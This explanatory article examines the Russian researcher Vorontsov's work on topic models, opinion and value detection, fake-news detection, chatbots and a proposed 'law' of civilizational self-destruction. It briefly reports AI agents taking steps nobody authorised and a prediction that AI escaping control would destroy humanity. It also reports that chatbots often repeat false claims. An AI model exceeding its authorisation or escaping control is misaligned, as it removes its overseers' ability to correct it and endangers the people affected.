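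They judged topics by coherence, which measures how much more often a topic's 20 most probable words occur in the same documents than they would by chance. A topic counted as "good" if its coherence reached that of the top fifth of topics from ordinary ARTM-type models. They trained models up to 20 times on each of five Russian and English collections, and kept the best run for models that start afresh each time. The table shows results for 3,404 texts from the Russian popular science site PostNauka, with 20 topics, and 8,603 Russian Wikipedia articles, with 50 topics. ITAR2 is a variant with a different formula for pushing topics away.

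| Model | PostNauka: good topics | PostNauka: average coherence | Wikipedia: good topics | Wikipedia: average coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 25% | 0.73 | 24% | 0.83 |
| BERTopic | 75% | 1.16 | 70% | 1.34 |
| ITAR | 90% | 1.02 | 86% | 1.12 |
| ITAR2 | 90% | 1.00 | 96% | 1.23 |

On PostNauka, holding good topics in place gave 60% by itself and the other regularisers alone gave 50%, so ITAR needs both. It also predicts words somewhat less accurately than LDA, with a perplexity of 3,790 against 2,990.

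BERTopic, the neural competitor, uses a language model to turn each document into a list of numbers, groups documents whose numbers are close, and picks out the typical words of each group. ITAR found more topics above the coherence threshold, but BERTopic had higher average coherence on both collections. The count also favors ITAR because it saves topics for their coherence, the same property being judged. When Gorbulev and colleagues instead measured the length of the stretches of text that belong to one topic, ITAR did only about as well as the best of the models that start from scratch.

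How closely coherence matches human judgments of topics also varies between datasets. Khodorchenko and colleagues found that a version of it had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings on Russian news but only 0.36 on Amazon food reviews. Ratings by the language model GPT-4o had more consistent correlations, at 0.64 and 0.66. They think neural methods may capture meaning better, but that ARTM is fast and cheap to run, while running a large language model over a huge collection is still expensive.

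These comparisons date from 2024, and BERT, which BERTopic is named after, dates from 2018. The comparisons are therefore poor evidence of how ARTM would do against a 2026 language model that reads the documents and proposes the themes itself. ARTM probably still costs less to run on millions of documents, and its tables of probabilities are easy to inspect.

### Opinions and values in texts

An ordinary topic model would group together two texts that describe the same event in the same words but take opposite sides. Feldman, Sadekova and Vorontsov addressed this problem in *Combining Facts, Semantic Roles and Sentiment Lexicon in a Generative Model for Opinion Mining* (2020), and Vorontsov's 2021 slides for the Academy's Presidium illustrate the idea with two texts about Ukraine. "Poroshenko" (a former president of Ukraine), "Russia" and "Ukraine" are equally frequent in both. "Poroshenko"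 is the grammatical subject in the first text and the object in the second. "Russia" is an agent, meaning it performs an action, in the first and a location in the second. The negative words are attached to "Russia" and "Kremlin" in one text and to "Kyiv" and "Ukraine" in the other.

The three researchers therefore gave the topic model semantic roles, in the linguist Charles Fillmore's sense, and positive or negative tone as separate kinds of data about each document, alongside its words and the people and things it mentions. They treated an opinion as a recurring combination of these features. The model can look for such combinations without anyone first labelling the texts by opinion, which is useful for a new event. The slides explain how the method is meant to work but give no dataset size or success rate. Vorontsov presented it as one part of a wider programme for detecting manipulation.

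He and his colleagues went back to labelled examples to detect human values. *Automated Detection of Human Values in Texts* (2025), by Rink, Maysuradze and colleagues, with Vorontsov as the last of eight authors, uses Russian social media posts from a project that ran in 2023–2024. Annotators labelled the posts for 105 values, in a hierarchy of broad groups and narrower values, and marked whether the tone towards each was positive or negative. The team compared a model based on the language model RoBERTa, which they trained on the annotated posts, with Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, a larger language model that they gave written instructions.

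They scored both models by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases the model finds. A model that is right about three-quarters of the cases it flags but finds only half of the true cases has an F1 of 0.6. On the broad groups, the two models scored almost the same, with 0.753 for RoBERTa and 0.739 for Qwen. On the narrower values, RoBERTa scored 0.274 and Qwen 0.537.

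The likely reason is a shortage of examples. The team found that RoBERTa's score on a value rose almost linearly with the number of annotated training examples, and with 105 values, many must be rare. Qwen can draw on its earlier training. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, cite the study as evidence that dataset design and label distribution affect performance. They add that the task is hard for any model because a sentence may express no value, one or several. Even Qwen's score of 0.537 is too low to trust the label on a single post, though the scores for broad groups may be good enough to compare large collections.

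## Views on fakes, generative AI and information hygiene

At a meeting on AI and information security on 23 November 2021, Vorontsov told the Presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences that researchers who try to detect fake news have defined their job too narrowly. He spoke about using AI to protect the state and society from harmful information. In his slides he described post-truth, in which emotion and personal belief shape opinion more than facts do, as an instrument of "soft power" in hybrid wars.

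### Twelve tasks instead of seven

Vorontsov started from *Fighting post-truth using natural language processing*, a 2020 review by Estela Saquete and colleagues that divides the field into seven lines of research. Five of his twelve tasks regroup these seven: detecting deception, checking facts, finding where texts take sides or disagree, detecting clickbait, and rating how far a source can be trusted. He added the other seven: detecting manipulative techniques, identifying what a text leaves out, picking out the building blocks of a worldview ("ideologemes" and "mythologemes"), estimating readers' emotional reactions, identifying a text's target audience, predicting how fast a text will spread, and detecting direct aggression such as threats or recruitment. His reason was that propaganda also works through half-truths and silence, so a text can mislead without containing a false sentence.

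Most of these tasks take one of four forms. In the simplest, the program classifies a single text. A fact-checking program, for example, grades a text on a scale from true to false, sometimes after another program has picked out the sentences worth checking.

Other tasks involve a pair of texts. Clickbait detection compares a headline with its article. Stance detection classifies a text as agreeing with a claim, disagreeing with it, discussing it without taking a side, or being unrelated to it.

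In markup, the program highlights and labels fragments of a text, much as a teacher marks an essay. It flags needless repetition, categorical statements, or impersonal verbs that hide who did what. Officials and academics also write like this, so a single mark is weak evidence of deceit. Finally, clustering groups texts by opinion or worldview without labelled examples, and Vorontsov saw a use for his topic models in this task.

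He cited these results from earlier research:

| Task | Results |
|---|---|
| Deception | Accuracy or F1 of 70–92%, depending on the task |
| Stance | F1 up to 97% on news, accuracy up to 68% on Twitter |
| Controversy and polarization | Accuracy of 73–83% on Wikipedia |
| Clickbait | Accuracy up to 86%, F1 up to 68% |
| Credibility of a source or story | Accuracy up to 81% |

Accuracy overstates how well a program detects a rare class. Suppose 25 of 100 headlines are clickbait, and a program flags 22, 16 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 85%, but its F1 is only 68%, because it misses nine clickbait headlines and wrongly flags six others. A program that never flagged anything would still have an accuracy of 75%. Vorontsov also noted that deception detectors are hard to transfer from one dataset to another, so the 92% may not hold if a detector is moved from, say, court testimony to product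 reviews.

He gave no figures for fact-checking or for any of his seven additions, yet he concluded that existing methods could solve all these tasks. That was optimistic, because a program needs other texts that contain the missing fact to detect an omission, and someone has to decide whether the fact was important enough to include.

### "Irrefutable lies" and information hygiene

Vorontsov explained his views at more length in an undated interview with Scientific Russia, a popular science site. He discusses the Presidium talk in it, so it took place after November 2021. He also mentions recently starting a blog on Yandex Zen, which Yandex sold to VK in September 2022, so the interview was probably before then.

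MSU was setting up his laboratory at the time. He said it would develop ways to detect fakes, verbal manipulation and polarized opinion, and study the psychological and emotional effects of texts, both good and bad. He was its head by 21 February 2024, when he gave the talk *Мастерская знаний* ("Knowledge workshop") at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. The talk was about how to collect and compare sound knowledge scattered around the world.

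In the interview, he was most worried about lies that survive refutation. He said that a lie can have many versions while the truth has only one, and that all of them stay on the internet, along with the rebuttals and the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He compared fakes to the decoys that a missile releases to confuse air defences. His main example of an "irrefutable lie" was the claim that the Moon landings were faked. Citing the Russian pollster VCIOM, he said that about half of Russians believe this, because it is comforting to think of a rival as weak and deceitful.

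Vorontsov said that information hygiene begins with asking how we know what we know. This includes asking where a claim comes from, whether the source gains from distorting it, and whether there is an ideology behind it. He was dismissive of general advice to "think critically", since nearly everyone believes they already do. He wanted schools to teach cognitive biases, propaganda and the history of scientific errors through real cases.

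These questions are also useful for checking the interview itself. Near the end, Vorontsov quotes advice from Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* on ruining an enemy state by spreading whispers in its capital that the prince is robbing the people. The passage is not in the treatise's thirteen chapters. The error supports his case for the software he wanted, since it shows that even a specialist in fakes can repeat a false quotation.

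He proposed protection at three levels. The state would monitor information on a large scale, going beyond what Roskomnadzor, the regulator that blocks websites, does now. Fact-checkers, mostly journalists and volunteers, would get better search tools. Readers would have a program, such as a browser extension, that warns them about manipulation or omissions and links to evidence and other opinions. He thought such programs would become as ordinary as spam filters.

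There has been some progress at the second level. HSE University's *AI Assists with Fact-Checking* describes a tool its researchers made to speed up verification. Vorontsov had also complained that AI specialists and scholars of information warfare hardly work together. Berezhnaya, Dovbysh and colleagues, who wrote *Фейк vs фактчекинг* ("Fake vs fact-checking"), are the kind of mixed group he wanted and include media scholars and a specialist in data analysis.

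### Who decides what is false?

A program learns what counts as manipulative or hostile from labelled examples, so it learns the judgement of whoever labelled them. *SWARM*, a dataset from September 2026, illustrates this from the opposite political side. It turns pro-Kremlin narratives into queries in nine languages, runs them on four search engines, and uses annotators to label whether each document supports the narrative. This is stance detection, in the terms of Vorontsov's talk. A laboratory in Moscow could apply the same method to a list of narratives that the Kremlin dislikes.

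In Russia the state ultimately decides what gets such labels. It has fined people for some kinds of "fake news" since 2019, although Vorontsov listed fakes among the things legislation does not cover. In March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, parliament made it a crime to spread "knowingly false information" about the armed forces, with a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. That December a court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for talking on YouTube about the killing of civilians in Bucha.

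Fact-checkers are not always independent of the state. Sergey Nazarenko's MSU lecture *Искусственный интеллект в эпоху постправды* ("Artificial intelligence in the post-truth era") describes a project by the Russian non-profit Dialog Regions that takes tips from executive authorities and checks some claims with their help. This is reasonable for a rumour about bus timetables, but not for a claim about the authorities' own conduct. Vorontsov's plan would also have the state monitor the information space for fakes, although the Russian state uses fakes itself. *The use of AI in Russian disinformation campaigns* (Osadchuk, 2025) lists fake videos and false-flag operations among the methods Russia uses against Ukraine.

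Vorontsov saw part of this problem. He said that the state cannot ban everything and that balancing security against free speech requires a public consensus, "an explicit or implicit agreement between authorities and civil society". He also thought it was wrong to forbid people to read manipulative texts and that software should give them hints and links instead.

The case for hints is strong because detectors make many mistakes. Suppose one message in 100 is deceptive, and a detector flags 90% of the deceptive messages and 10% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 messages, it flags 90 deceptive ones and 990 honest ones, so eleven of every twelve warnings are wrong. A reader can ignore a wrong hint, but not a blocked page or a criminal charge. Vorontsov offered hints as protection for individual readers, but nothing in his plan stops the state from using the same detector to decide whom to block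 or prosecute.

His appeal to consensus is less convincing. Nobody can tell implicit agreement from fear when people can go to prison for contradicting the army. Censorship also limits the data, because a program can only find an omission or a disagreement if its collection includes texts from the other side, and Roskomnadzor has blocked many of the outlets that published them.

It is also unclear whether Vorontsov always wants to protect the truth. He said that "propaganda" and "ideology" were once neutral words and that people can spread constructive ideas as well as destructive ones. He thought that propaganda in the 1990s gave Russians "a national inferiority complex", and that China was wiser to judge that Mao was right 70% of the time. He admitted that the figure was made up but preferred it anyway because, he argued, people find it easier to improve their country if they think they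 have only minor mistakes to correct. A reader who followed his advice on information hygiene would ask where the figure came from and who gains from it, and would have to reject it.

### Chatbots

Vorontsov's fullest remarks on chatbots appeared on 22 April 2024 in Sputnik International's *Why Russia's Approach to Artificial Intelligence May Save Civilization*. He probably made them a year earlier, because he mentions that "in late March" researchers reported glimpses of general AI in GPT-4, and a team at Microsoft made that claim in March 2023. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and some of the article's claims are Sputnik's rather than Vorontsov's, including the headline and the idea that Russia can offer a new approach based on "traditional values". None of Vorontsov's quoted remarks mentions Russia.

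He called ChatGPT a revolutionary breakthrough that was close to intelligence but not there yet. In his view, people imagine that it has thoughts and a personality because it writes meaningful text, when it only selects the next word. They then trust its answers without checking them, although it mixes up facts and was trained on false articles as well as true ones. He also cited a study that found ChatGPT had the liberal, green politics of an average software engineer from the San Francisco Bay Area.

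Some of Vorontsov's claims are out of date. He said that language models could not quote word for word, link to primary sources or judge how reliable a source was. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already adding links to its answers in February 2023, and chatbots now do this routinely. Choosing the next word also doesn't limit a model as much as he implied, since systems that search the web, run programs and work on a task for hours still choose one word after another. Whether they think depends on the definition of thinking, but saying that they make no decisions is now misleading.

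Later evidence gives more support to his worry about false information. According to Українська правда's *ChatGPT, Meta AI and other chatbots lie twice as often*, the research company NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about controversial news topics on which false claims were circulating, and they repeated the false claim 35% of the time on average. The ten included Perplexity, which is built around web search, so access to sources does not by itself prevent the problem.

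Researchers also still study political bias. In *Об идеологических предвзятостях генеративного ИИ* ("On the ideological biases of generative AI"), Baysha and Trofimov (2026) examine how ChatGPT presents the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and warn that a model trained on Western media may reproduce a Western worldview. The bias may also depend on the user's language, which *Friend or Foe?* (2026) treats as an "ideological switch" in how open-weight models, which anyone can download, respond to Russian disinformation.

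Vorontsov proposed two principles for chatbots. They should stay neutral in social conflicts and present the reasonable positions of all sides, and they should check facts and identify fakes so that they don't mislead people. He hoped chatbots could even reduce polarization. But the two principles conflict when one side is lying. He would presumably want a chatbot to say that the Moon landings happened. But a company in Russia could be breaking the law if its chatbot was asked about the war in Ukraine and gave the Ukrainian account of Bucha.

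His newer work on this subject is technical. Pukemo, Levykin and colleagues (2025), with Vorontsov as last author, built a three-stage system that detects invented facts in text written by language models. The system ranked first for English in Mu-SHROOM, an international contest in which programs had to check claims against reliable sources. There is no sign of a public statement by him about chatbots from 2025 or 2026.

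### People or technology

In the Scientific Russia interview, Vorontsov said that risks come from how people use technology, not from technology itself. He gave the example of an axe, which people can use to build a house or, as in *Crime and Punishment*, to kill an old woman. He therefore thinks developers must choose "the light or the dark side". He said he would never work on technology that generates fakes but would like to create technology that recognizes them.

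Tools for detecting fake news are hard to separate from tools for producing it. *Fake news detection by large language models* (2025), a study in the journal of MSU's journalism faculty, examines the use of language models both to detect fake news and to edit false stories so that they seem more credible. A good detector can also help a forger, who only has to keep rewriting a text until the detector no longer flags it.

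The axe is also a poor comparison for the harm Vorontsov discusses most, the growth of "information bubbles". He blamed much of this growth on social networks, search engines and recommendation systems, and said this was what he meant by technology running out of control. Users do not set out to live in a bubble, and a platform can create one just by trying to please them. The people who built these systems may deserve the blame, but the bubbles can form without anyone using the systems for an evil purpose.

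AI agents weaken his claim further. An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, and some agents have taken steps that nobody authorised. People decided to build and release these agents, which is a good reason to hold developers responsible. But worrying about bad users is no longer enough, because a well-meaning user can also set off the harm.

Two leaders of the Academy have spoken about controlling AI itself. In September 2026 its president, Gennady Krasnikov, proposed that one AI should control the development of another, according to the news site Moskva 24. At a press conference for International Neurologist Day, a vice-president, the neurologist Mikhail Piradov, predicted that AI would destroy humanity if it escaped control, because algorithms that think faster than people would not need them. The Moskva news agency reported his prediction without giving any evidence beyond that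 argument.

### A "law" of self-destruction

Vorontsov made his broadest claim in the Sputnik article, where he ventured to formulate a "law of the preservation of civilization". He said that the probability of a civilization destroying itself is proportional to the product of three quantities: the energy it generates (E), the amount of existentially dangerous technology it has (T), and the number of people who will do anything for personal power (N). He put this in words, but it amounts to

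P = k × E × T × N

where k is an unknown constant. Doubling any one of the three quantities doubles the risk, and doubling all three multiplies it by eight.

Reducing any of the three quantities would lower the risk, but energy use is unlikely to fall. Arutyunov (2021), writing in the Academy's journal, argues that civilization cannot progress without using ever more energy. If energy use grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, and the product of the other two quantities has to halve in that time to keep the risk constant. Dangerous inventions are hard to undo, so the remaining quantity to reduce is the one concerning people who want power. This may be why Vorontsov called for a new "civilizational thinking" to replace the "technocratic and individualistic" kind.

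The law also implies that if there were no people willing to do anything for power, there would be no risk, however many dangerous technologies existed. This leaves out a nuclear war that starts with a false alarm, a virus that escapes from a laboratory by accident, and an AI that acts against everyone's wishes. The comparison with the axe has the same weakness.

Nobody could calculate the risk from the law as Vorontsov stated it. Energy can be measured, but the law oddly implies that a solar farm adds as much danger as a coal plant with the same output. It is unclear whether nuclear weapons count as one dangerous technology or as thousands. People's willingness to do anything for power is hard to observe until they get the chance, and one such person in command of an arsenal matters more than a thousand without one. Vorontsov also gave no time period, so the probability could be for a year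 or for all time.

Strict proportionality fails for large risks. If the probability over a century were 20%, doubling all three quantities would raise it to 160%. The usual fix is to treat the product as a rate, so that P = 1 − e^(−kETN), and the same doubling then raises 20% to about 83%. However, k is still unknown. Estimating it would require records of many civilizations, including some that had destroyed themselves, but only ours is available for study, and it has not destroyed itself.
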